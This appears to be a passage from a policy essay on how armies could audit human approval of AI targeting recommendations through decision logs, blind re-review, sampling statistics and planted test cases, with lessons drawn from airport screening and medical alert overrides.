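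Parts of these bills are now in the annual defence authorisation bill for 2027, and each chamber has its own version of that bill. The Senate version would create an incident repository (section 1647) and require a clear, accountable human chain of command (section 1653). The House version would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities (section 1502). Negotiators merge the two versions into a compromise, which usually comes to a vote in December or January.

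An incident repository is useful, but it records only cases where someone recognised that something went wrong, so it contains no routine approvals to compare with the bad ones. If 40 of 50 recorded incidents involved a dismissed warning, that would not show that dismissals are linked to errors, because officers may dismiss warnings in 80 percent of all approvals.

Section 1524 of the House version comes closest to regulating the log. It would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and add requirements for auditability and traceability, though the Pentagon would still decide what "auditability" means. The 2023 version of the directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not software that only recommends targets. The House wording would extend it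 to systems for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Maven would clearly qualify as such a system.

President Trump separately ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 on removing "unnecessary barriers" to the use of AI. The memorandum also calls for assurance that AI is reliable and lawful, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it names no office to provide it. A directive is also a weak place for record-keeping rules because, as Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal, the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise directives without asking Congress.

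Allied rules are similarly broad. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include "explainability and traceability", and the British defence ministry's 2022 principles include responsibility and understanding. Neither set lists what a record of a targeting decision must contain. Academic proposals often omit this too. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) calls for developers to build in auditability from the design stage and for armies to maintain it at every stage of targeting, but does not specify what the records should contain.

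A statute can specify what a log must record without fixing the technology. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, does this for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database that the software searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A targeting log would need to record more.

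*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026) would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on the use of AI in strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June 2026. The report would cover errors, false positives, and any targeting choices a system made without human confirmation. The Pentagon could list the approvals from logs with very little detail, but to find false positives it would also have to learn what its forces had actually hit.

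### Unread files and copied reasons

An officer who knows that inspectors count opened documents can open six attachments in four seconds and leave a record of having consulted everything. Inspectors can detect this from the timestamps, so a more cautious officer will space out the clicks. Software designers can also make the record less useful by accident, for example by putting all the evidence on one page. The log then lists every item as opened in every file, so inspectors can't use it to tell careful officers from careless ones.

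Officers with long queues may also open documents out of routine, with no intent to deceive. The order in which they open them can be a clue. An officer looking for something tends to go back and forth, perhaps from an intercept to a map and back, and to take a different path through each file. If an officer opens items one to six in the same order 200 times in a row, the order probably doesn't depend on their contents.

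Warnings also become less effective when there are too many of them. If 700 of 1,000 targets carry an alert about old intelligence, an officer who stops for each one will not finish the list. If the officer stops for none, the log will show 700 identical dismissals, which are much stronger evidence against whoever sent out the list than against the officer. A log of warnings is most useful when warnings are rare, or when the program ranks them so that a fence and a new entrance beside a naval base stand out from a file that is only a month overdue.

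Written reasons should reveal more than clicks, but people who write the same kind of reason all day start to copy it. An inspector can search for repeated sentences, like the one in 212 of 240 approvals. Repetition doesn't prove that the officer gave the targets too little thought, because the same reason may apply to 50 launchers in open fields. The search is also becoming less useful, because a language model, like those built into Maven, can write 240 different justifications as easily as one. A log should therefore record whether the officer typed a reason, pasted it or had software draft it, since a reason that the software drafted for its own recommendation isn't evidence of what the officer thought.

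Menus are quicker because an officer only has to pick "matches known pattern" or "multiple sources" from a list, and headquarters can count the answers. But a hurried officer will often take the first option the program accepts, and the list may lack the true reason, such as "the colonel wants it today". Doctors who dismiss computer alerts face similar menus, and hospitals have checked some of their answers against patient records. Shuffling the options would help reveal careless choices. If "multiple sources" is the most common answer only when it is at the top, officers are not reading the menu.

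Some programs require a reason only when the user disagrees. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend action on individual cases. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 showed that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office says that a human remains responsible for each decision.

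Requiring reasons only for rejections discourages officers from rejecting targets. It also leaves investigators without an explanation of why someone approved a strike that killed the wrong people. Requiring reasons for every approval would be slow, but a sample would be enough. The program could pick one approval in 20 at random, after the officer has decided, and prompt the officer to name the piece of evidence that mattered most. At 80 targets an hour, the officer would answer four questions an hour. If each took two minutes, that would take eight minutes of every hour and give an inspector about 30 answers from an eight-hour shift to compare with the documents the officer opened.

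Later edits need the same protection. Officers on a busy shift may write their notes at the end of the day, when they know which strikes went badly. A program can allow corrections as long as it keeps the original entry, the new one, and the name of whoever made the change.

### Who may read the logs

Armies cannot publish their targeting logs in full, because a list of the intercepts behind a strike reveals whose phones the army can listen to, and naming an informant can get that person killed. But someone other than the commander whose decisions a log records should also be able to open it.

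A command under scrutiny can restrict access to the evidence, as happened in the Minab inquiry. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites people who said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation's interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see them. Commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used that material to avoid similar mistakes. Central Command had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other sources. One US official denied this was improper, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and the two could not run at the same time, but another source said they could have.

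The people who examine records also need protection. In 2025 a third-stage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found that American strikes had done less damage to Iran's nuclear programme than President Trump had said. One of Cohen's sources said that Trump and his defence secretary were angry with the agency's leadership after the press reported the assessment. The agency's director later lost his job. An analyst who finds in a log that a general dismissed a warning will have that case in mind when deciding whether to report it.

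Different readers need different parts of the log. A unit's supervisors could see workload and patterns in which evidence officers open, because they can fix problems with either within days. An inspector outside the chain of command could see everything, including the raw evidence, and could give a second reviewer the same file without the first decision. Lawmakers with security clearance could see the full record of a disputed strike. The public could see totals that would not expose a source or a target, such as the share of approvals in which someone opened the raw evidence, or the share of warnings that officers dismissed without opening anything else.

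Who stores the records matters as much as who may read them. If the unit or its software contractor holds the only copy, either can lose it or let it expire. A program could send each entry to a separate archive as the officer makes it, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. The archive should keep entries for years, since the failures behind the strike on Minab went back at least to 2019.

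## Independent re-review and planted test cases

An archive that preserves a file as the officer saw it lets a second person judge the same case. In a blind re-review, that person knows neither the first decision nor the machine's output. An army can also plant recommendations in the queue that it knows are wrong and count how many the officers reject. These two methods come closest to measuring the catch rate, because both compare an officer's decisions with a separate answer.

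### Setting up a blind re-review

A computer should draw the sample at random from both approvals and rejections, because re-reviewers can't tell from approvals alone how many of the software's errors the officers caught. If 5 percent of approvals were wrong, the software may have been wrong 5 percent of the time while the officers approved everything, or it may have been wrong about 20 percent of the time and the officers caught four-fifths of the errors.

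Re-reviewers should come from outside the unit and should not depend on its commander for promotion. They should see the evidence that existed at the time, including anything the force held in other databases, but nothing that came to light afterwards. Someone who knows that a strike killed a family will find warning signs in the file that were easy to miss beforehand.

Deleting the label on a file does not fully hide the machine's output from re-reviewers. Software that flags a man may gather the calls that link him to militants and leave out the hundreds of calls to his sister and his employer, so the choice of evidence reveals the conclusion. The re-reviewers also know that every file they receive was once a recommendation. An army can reduce both problems by letting them search the raw data and by adding files on people the software never recommended as targets.

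Two people should judge each case separately, with a third to resolve disagreements. If careful analysts often reach different answers from the same file, the evidence probably doesn't settle the question, and it would be unfair to fault the officer for choosing either one.

The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when nearly all files are sound, because two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

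κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each rejected as many cases as they actually did, but chose them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two reviewers each reject 10 of 200 files, but only two files are on both lists. They agree on 184 files, or 92 percent. Chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is only 0.16. If the sample contained many more doubtful files and each reviewer rejected half of it, the same 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. An army should therefore include plenty of doubtful files when it tests its reviewers, and should not compare kappas from samples with very different mixes.

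### The officer's judgment and the machine's accuracy

After the re-reviewers record a verdict based on the evidence available at the time of the original review, they can look at what the army has learned since and give a second verdict, which may differ from the first.

| Did the evidence at the time support the strike? | What was really there? | What this says about an approval |
|---|---|---|
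| Yes | A military target | The officer and the machine were both right. |
| Yes | Civilians | The intelligence was wrong, and the officer could not have known. |
| No | A military target | The officer was lucky. |
| No | Civilians | The officer approved an error that a proper check could have caught. |

The first verdict evaluates the approver, and the second evaluates the recommendation. The sample check that reportedly found Lavender about 90 percent accurate evaluated only the recommendations, so it could not show how officers handled the roughly 10 percent that were wrong.

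A catch rate based on the first verdict counts only the errors that the evidence could have revealed. That is fair to the officer, but an army that used only this rate would overlook everyone it killed because its intelligence was wrong.

### How many cases to check

If re-reviewers check 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no errors, the army can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of its approvals are wrong. If the true error rate were 1 percent, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about one time in 20, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.05. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, so a sample of 30 rules out only error rates above about 10 percent. Even a 1 percent error rate would mean 130 wrong approvals among the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in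 Iran.

When the sample does contain errors, the margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of errors and n the number of cases. Twenty errors in 400 cases give an error rate of 5 percent, plus or minus about 2 points. Halving that margin would take 1,600 cases.

To estimate a catch rate, the army has to scale up its findings for approvals and rejections separately. Suppose officers approved 9,800 of 10,000 recommendations and rejected 200. If re-reviewers find that 5 percent of a sample of 400 approvals were wrong, then about 490 wrong recommendations got through. They also check all 200 rejections and find that 150 were right. The officers therefore caught about 150 of 640 errors, a catch rate of 23 percent. Because of the margin of error on the 5 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 35 percent. Even 35 percent is poor, so a sample of 400 approvals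 was enough to expose the problem.

### Truth after a strike

The second verdict depends on learning what was at the target, and a strike destroys much of the evidence. A missile that hits a house may kill the suspect and the neighbours who could have identified him, and burn his phone and papers. A secondary explosion suggests that a warehouse held ammunition, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it didn't. Investigators often cannot reach the site, and witnesses may have reasons to hide or exaggerate a dead man's links to an armed group.

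It can even be unclear who carried out a strike. Emily Tripp, the head of Airwars, told Bloomberg that her group had tracked some 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran but had difficulty establishing whether the United States or Israel was responsible. Her remarks appear in *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), a forum repost of a summary by the Russian broadcaster RT.

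The measured error rate can depend more on how an army counts unclear cases than on the cases it resolves. Suppose investigators review 100 strikes and find that 40 hit military targets and 10 hit civilian ones, but cannot settle the other 50. The true error rate is between 10 and 60 percent. An army that counts every unidentified man as a militant will report 10 percent. Leaving out the unclear cases gives 20 percent, which is right only if those cases resemble the ones investigators could settle.

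Mistaken rejections are even harder to count fairly. The army will probably hear about a man it spared who later fires a rocket, but not about one who goes on teaching at a school, so its officers' rejections will seem mistaken more often than they were.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to check whether human approval is substantive. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025. Shoker and Dorsey want independent auditors to examine both how people and software work together and how the software performs on its own.

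### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

Re-reviewers who rely on the same faulty intelligence as the officer will repeat the officer's mistake. In the Minab case, the analyst's correction about the school never reached the military's target database. Two re-reviewers with access only to the database would probably both have approved the strike, and their agreement would have raised kappa. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) similarly warn that a human reviewer and a second AI model checking automated work may both use the same incorrect reference material.

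Reviewers' shared habits can undermine re-review as much as shared data can. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51 percent of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote among seven students did worse than a single student. Voting helps only when reviewers are usually right. If three reviewers each have an independent 40 percent chance of catching a bad file, a majority vote catches only 35 percent of bad files.

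If a single objection triggers a closer look, the same three reviewers catch 78 percent, but they also raise more false alarms. No voting rule helps when the evidence of the error is missing from all three files. At least one re-reviewer should therefore start with sources outside the target database, such as commercial satellite images taken in the weeks before the strike.

### Friendly reviewers, open files and missing ones

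The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for former soldiers, has re-reviewed its own work for decades. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 of its cases. Staff lawyers checked a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' drafts, and the board told Congress that its decisions were 91 to 95 percent accurate. Yet when the lawyers found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case came back to the board nearly three-quarters of the time, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

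Veterans appeal the decisions they object to, so appealed cases are not typical and the true error rate may be far below three-quarters. The lawyers checked a random selection of decisions, which allowed a fairer comparison. Checked decisions were just as likely to be returned on appeal as unchecked ones.

GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's audit office, describes monthly samples of about 137 cases under the old appeals system and 164 under the new one, designed to estimate accuracy to within 5 points each month and 1.5 points over a year. The sampling was sound, but reviewers looked only for "undebatable" mistakes, and they told the judge about one only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The margin of error accounts only for chance in sampling, so it doesn't reflect mistakes that such a narrow definition of error leaves out. A military reviewer who asks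 whether any reasonable officer could have approved a strike might find four errors in 400 files, while one who asks whether the evidence supported it might find 20.

The veterans' board also let its reviewers see the decision they were checking. In a targeting review, seeing the approver's signature encourages the same deference that the review is supposed to detect. An army can measure this effect by taking a random sample of cases and hiding the first decision in half of them. If reviewers find errors in 12 percent of the cases where the decision is hidden and 5 percent of those where it is shown, seeing the decision has made them miss more than half of the errors they would otherwise have found.

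A unit that chooses its own sample will tend to submit its tidiest files. A random sample is biased in the same way if the awkward files go missing. If re-reviewers request 400 files, receive 360 and find errors in 18, the error rate among the files received is 5 percent. If all 40 missing files were also wrong, the rate across the full sample would be 14.5 percent. Reporting both figures gives the unit a reason to find the missing files.

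Re-review has a workload problem too. If two people each spend an hour on every file, 600 files take 1,200 hours, or ten working days for a team of 15. If the team falls months behind, its findings arrive after the officers have moved on and the software has changed. If it hurries to catch up, the re-review can become a rubber stamp too. Re-reviewers therefore need a limited caseload and some planted test cases of their own.

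### False guns in real luggage

Airports have long used planted test cases. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that American airports would soon use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. According to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, airports now typically do this to 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the weapon was inserted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss, and in the European Union a screener whose score falls too low must take extra training.

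Buser and colleagues examined about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more false weapons also found more real ones, so the planted cases were useful for telling strong screeners from weak ones. But the screeners caught only 79 percent of the smuggled items, less than their score on the false images, so the planted cases overstated how much they would catch.

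Judging one person takes many tests. About 100 per screener were enough for a rough ranking in the earlier years, when the false weapons were hard enough to find. Buser and colleagues recommend higher reliability for scores that have consequences for an individual. Reaching their recommended minimum took about 214 tests per screener on average, and reaching the level they consider ideal took about 480. In most half-years, more than half the screeners saw too few tests to reach the ideal level. As average scores rose, the ranking became less reliable because nearly everyone was close to the maximum. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the pictures.

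Some tests are also easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags. The average score at that airport was 88 percent. If screeners recognised every flawed image as a test and caught it, their score on the realistic ones would be only about 82 percent.

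Planted cases can show when reviewers become less reliable, as well as how reliable they are on average. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. An army could use planted cases to find out how long an analyst can review targets before needing a break.

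### Scoring a planted test for targeting

A planted targeting file might contain intercepts from another man with the same name, or list a building as a barracks when recent imagery shows it is a clinic. If officers catch 30 of 50 such files, their catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 72 percent. That is precise enough to show that officers miss many errors, but not to distinguish a unit that catches 60 percent from one that catches 65. An officer who handles 80 files a day, 3 percent of them planted, would take about 21 days to see 50 planted files.

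The test also needs planted files that are correct, to measure false rejections. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′, the measure of an observer's skill, would be about 0.25 in their example. That is precise enough to detect a large shortfall in skill but not a small decline from one test to the next.

They also propose testing people with and without their usual automated check. An army could show the same altered files to two randomly chosen groups of officers and give only one group the software's recommendation. If the officers with the recommendation catch 50 percent of the errors and those without it catch 80 percent, the recommendation is making officers overlook errors they would otherwise catch.

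Even highly trained people can score low on such tests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues had planted.

### Why rare errors get through

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which reducing the share of bags with a weapon from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the share of weapons that people missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when targets appear in 10 percent of images or fewer. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

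People may miss rare targets because they expect to find nothing and stop looking sooner, or because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on rare and common targets and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Most of this research concerns searching pictures, which is a different task from reading intercepts, but the same danger seems likely wherever an analyst reviews hundreds of good files before a bad one.

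Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that making people wait before they answer does not cure the problem, which is another reason to doubt minimum review times. Planting extra targets did help. In their first experiment, people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of 250 ordinary images. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 more images with a T and told people afterwards whether there had been one.

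Planting errors improves the performance being measured, which is good for safety but makes the results harder to interpret. If the software is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases and testers plant errors in another 3 percent, officers meet errors about seven times as often as usual. They will probably be more alert, so their score will overstate how well they catch errors once the planting stops. If the software is already wrong 10 percent of the time, the same planting has much less effect. An exercise in which half the files are wrong is likely to overstate officers' performance the most.

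Epping and colleagues found this effect on a commercial platform where 290 people labelled blood cells for prizes. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. The researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20 to 50 percent and left it at 20 percent among the others. People then missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images as well, but raised more false alarms.

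The benefit may not extend to other kinds of error. Becker and colleagues had people look for both Ts and Os, but planted only one of the letters for some of them. Planting improved detection of that letter but not of the other. An army that plants only wrong coordinates may therefore train its officers to check coordinates, and still not learn whether they would notice that a naval building had become a school.

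### Live planting or exercises

Planting false targets is more dangerous than testing screeners with false guns, which endanger nobody if missed because they aren't there. An officer who misses a false target has approved a strike on a real place. The program would have to stop the file before it reached anyone who could fire, and that safeguard could fail. A colleague might read the coordinates off the screen and phone them to an artillery unit. The invented intelligence could also stay in the database and support a different strike months later. During an attack, a planted file would take minutes the officer needed for real ones.

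Exercises avoid these dangers, but the officers know that nobody will die and that someone is watching, so they may check more carefully than usual. Organisers can also measure the wrong thing. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise, and point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. Planting a few errors would have helped to show whether staff still noticed civilian sites such as clinics.

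Such tests seem to be rare. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) finds that many military systems are designed on the assumption that a human will step in to fix machine errors, but that testers generally do not check this assumption effectively. One difficulty it mentions is that people can work through only a few cases. AI companies have a similar gap. Outside testers have planted flaws to test the companies' automated monitors, but according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

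For a program like Maven, which can handle a target from detection to a strike order, exercises are a better choice than planting false files in live operations. An army can make exercises more realistic by replaying a busy day from the previous month at its original pace, with a few altered files, on computers with no connection to weapons. Live planting is easier to justify at the first stage, when an analyst decides whether a recommendation deserves further work. Even at that stage, it would need two separate technical locks and a controller outside the unit who tracks each false file until someone deletes it.

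Staff learn to recognise planted test cases. If every planted file was created on the same morning, officers can reject files by their date, and a supervisor whose unit needs a good score may warn them that a test is coming. Testers can make the cases harder to recognise by varying the errors and retiring old cases, but they also need a way to tell when staff are recognising them. If officers catch 90 percent of planted errors but blind re-review shows that they catch only 23 percent of errors in real cases, they have probably learned to spot the tests, or the tests are too easy.

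## What alert overrides in medicine show

For decades, hospitals have counted how often doctors dismiss computer alerts, and have sometimes gone back to patients' records to find out whether the dismissals were justified. Doctors dismiss most of the alerts they receive, but this doesn't show that professionals resist deferring to machines, because dismissing an alert is usually the easy response. A doctor who has ordered a drug can click past the alert and finish the order, whereas heeding it may mean finding another drug. An officer who receives a target recommendation usually finishes sooner by approving it. A doctor who overrides 98 percent of alerts and an officer who rejects 2 percent of recommendations may therefore have the same habit of choosing the quickest response.

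A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it has a catch rate and a false rejection rate of 100 percent, and an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it has a rate of zero on both. Each is just as likely to refuse the machine's output when it is right as when it is wrong.

A doctor who ignores an alert does what they would have done without the software, because they chose the drug before the alert appeared. But an officer who approves a targeting recommendation without reading it may authorise an attack on someone whom nobody would otherwise have considered.

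### From order to override

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's record and a database of rules about drugs. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how this works at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. An allergy alert appears if the record lists an allergy to the ordered drug, another drug of the same class, or a drug that might cause a similar reaction. For example, an order for codeine triggers an alert if the patient has a recorded morphine allergy. The order then stops until the doctor agrees with the alert or overrides it and chooses a reason.

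Most such alerts are "soft stops", which a doctor can click past, rather than "hard stops", which do not let the doctor continue. At two Saudi hospitals that Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) studied in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the doctor could cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and leave the order unchanged.

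An alert can affect what a doctor does even when the doctor overrides it. A doctor may keep the order but plan an extra blood test. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, by Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, mentions observations of prescribers who overrode an alert but discussed its contents with the patient. The software still records these cases as overrides.

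### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

The most familiar estimate, that doctors override 49 to 96 percent of alerts, comes from a 2006 review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). A later review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found almost the same range, 46.2 to 96.2 percent, in 23 studies. It also collected re-reviews, in which pharmacists, doctors or nurses used patients' records and treatment guidelines to judge whether each override was appropriate.

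| Subject of the alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interactions between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The share of overrides judged appropriate varies so widely that an average would mean little. In two intensive care studies, for example, reviewers judged 27 percent and 87.5 percent of kidney-related overrides appropriate. Yet in the studies that reported agreement between reviewers, kappa was between 0.79 and 0.97. A high kappa shows that two reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way, but a team with other criteria might have reached a different verdict. Some of the variation may also come from differences in the alerts and patients.

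Only five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and for all five, Poly and colleagues list an increase in harmful drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

A high share of appropriate overrides does not prove that doctors are paying attention. If 80 percent of alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides all of them without reading them will be right 80 percent of the time. When doctors override nearly everything, the share of appropriate overrides mainly measures the quality of the software.

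The Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, and doctors overrode 95.2 percent of them. Two reviewers checked 307 overrides and judged 79 percent appropriate. Their sample contained about equal numbers of most kinds of alert, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80 percent of the total. Weighting each kind by how common it was raises the share of appropriate overrides to roughly 87 percent.

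Out of every 100 alerts, doctors accepted about 5 and wrongly overrode about 13. Even if all 5 accepted alerts were valid, doctors heeded only 5 of 18 valid alerts, or about 28 percent. The estimate is rough because the sample was small.

### Three hundred kidney alerts

*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) is a useful model because its re-review compared doctors who overrode nearly every alert with doctors who overrode somewhat fewer. The alerts concerned drugs that can damage weak kidneys or build up when the kidneys clear them too slowly. The software estimated each patient's kidney function from weight, age and a blood test, and suggested a different dose or another drug if the estimate was too low for the drug.

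Between 2009 and 2011, 584 prescribers at clinics affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals received 4,120 of these alerts and overrode 78.2 percent. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 alerts each accounted for almost half the total. Cho and colleagues randomly sampled 300 overrides from this group, 200 from the 25 prescribers who overrode most often (95.0 percent of the time on average) and 100 from the others (78.9 percent on average).

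Six clinicians had first agreed on criteria, which they revised until their judgments matched on more than 90 percent of 50 test cases. The criteria required a reviewer to look at six months of kidney results, search the record for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, and check whether the patient had already tried a substitute. One researcher applied them to all 300 overrides, and a physician then reviewed each case. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers knew that some cases came from frequent overriders but did not know any individual's override rate.

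The team removed 11 unusable cases, such as duplicates and missing records, leaving 289. The reviewers judged 85 of these (29.4 percent) appropriate. The share was 28.4 percent for the frequent overriders and 31.6 percent for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Out of every 100 alerts, the frequent overriders wrongly dismissed about 68 (95.0 × 0.716) and the others about 54 (78.9 × 0.684). The two groups look equally careful if an evaluator considers only the share of overrides that were wrong, so a fair comparison also needs the override rate.

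Reviewers judged about 36 percent of overrides appropriate when the prescriber was renewing a drug, but only about 5 percent when the drug was new to the patient. Some difference is reasonable, because a patient's past experience with a drug is evidence about its safety.

The reviewers knew that every case was an override, so the re-review was not fully blind. They also relied partly on the record when judging prescribers, and could have faulted a doctor who had a good reason that nobody wrote down. Without a sample of accepted alerts, the study cannot show how well prescribers told good alerts from bad ones.

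### The same response to different evidence

The Alabama hospital's data can be used to test whether doctors consider the evidence, with no need to re-review their decisions. In 2023 the hospital's software issued 101,492 allergy alerts to prescribers, who overrode 98.9 percent. In 70 percent of cases the patient had already received the drug at that hospital, often after someone had recorded the allergy. A doctor who considers the evidence should be more willing to override in these cases than when there is no sign the patient has taken the drug before.

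The override rates were 98.9 percent for patients who had received the drug and 98.8 percent for those with no record of receiving it. Severity made little difference either. Doctors overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 percent of the rest. With this many alerts, such small gaps can be statistically significant without mattering in practice.

Doctors may have known facts missing from the data, such as a patient having taken the drug safely at home. They may also have read the allergy list before ordering, in which case the alert would have added no information. But careful judgment would be very unlikely to produce nearly the same override rate in every group. Masud and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors override most alerts automatically.

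An army could run the same test by comparing rejection rates for names based on two independent sources and names based on one old phone number.

The Mayo Clinic's data are larger and cover alerts other than those about drug interactions and allergies. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted 3.7 million pop-up alerts of about 1,500 kinds in the first half of 2023. Eleven kinds produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode about 95 percent of the alerts of those eleven kinds and 75 percent of the rest.

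Many of the worst alerts appeared at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. One prompted doctors to verify the list of drugs a patient took at home, but it also appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished checking it. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff overrode it 99 percent of the time. Another, about patients who might be suicidal, could appear because of an old diagnosis of depression even if the patient was in hospital for something else.

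Overrides of one infection-control alert rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. The team found no fault in the alert's logic and no change to the software. An army could see a similar jump in rejections of targeting recommendations when fighting moves to a new city, even if its officers and software stay the same.

### What causes alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop engaging with alerts because there are too many or because too few are relevant. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for it. One is overload, in which people have too much information to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

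One study examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, including about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers compared each clinician's acceptance rate with the number of patients and visits per year, the complexity of the work, and the share of alerts that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

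Each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30 percent, while the amount of work had no measurable effect. A clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders would therefore accept 14 percent with one more per visit, and about 10 percent with two more. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats lowered acceptance by 10 percent. Clinicians whose patients had more illnesses also accepted fewer reminders, but this effect narrowly lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

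For drug alerts, the effects of repetition and of patients' illnesses were of similar size but not statistically significant in the full analysis. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of these alerts, so the rate could not fall much. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent, about four times the rate for physicians.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. However, they cite a study of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

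The workload finding suggests that an evaluator should count how many decisions each case requires and how many are repeats, as well as how many cases a person handles. It doesn't show that officers can handle long queues safely, because yearly visit totals don't measure what happens on a single busy afternoon and the clinicians' workloads were not random.

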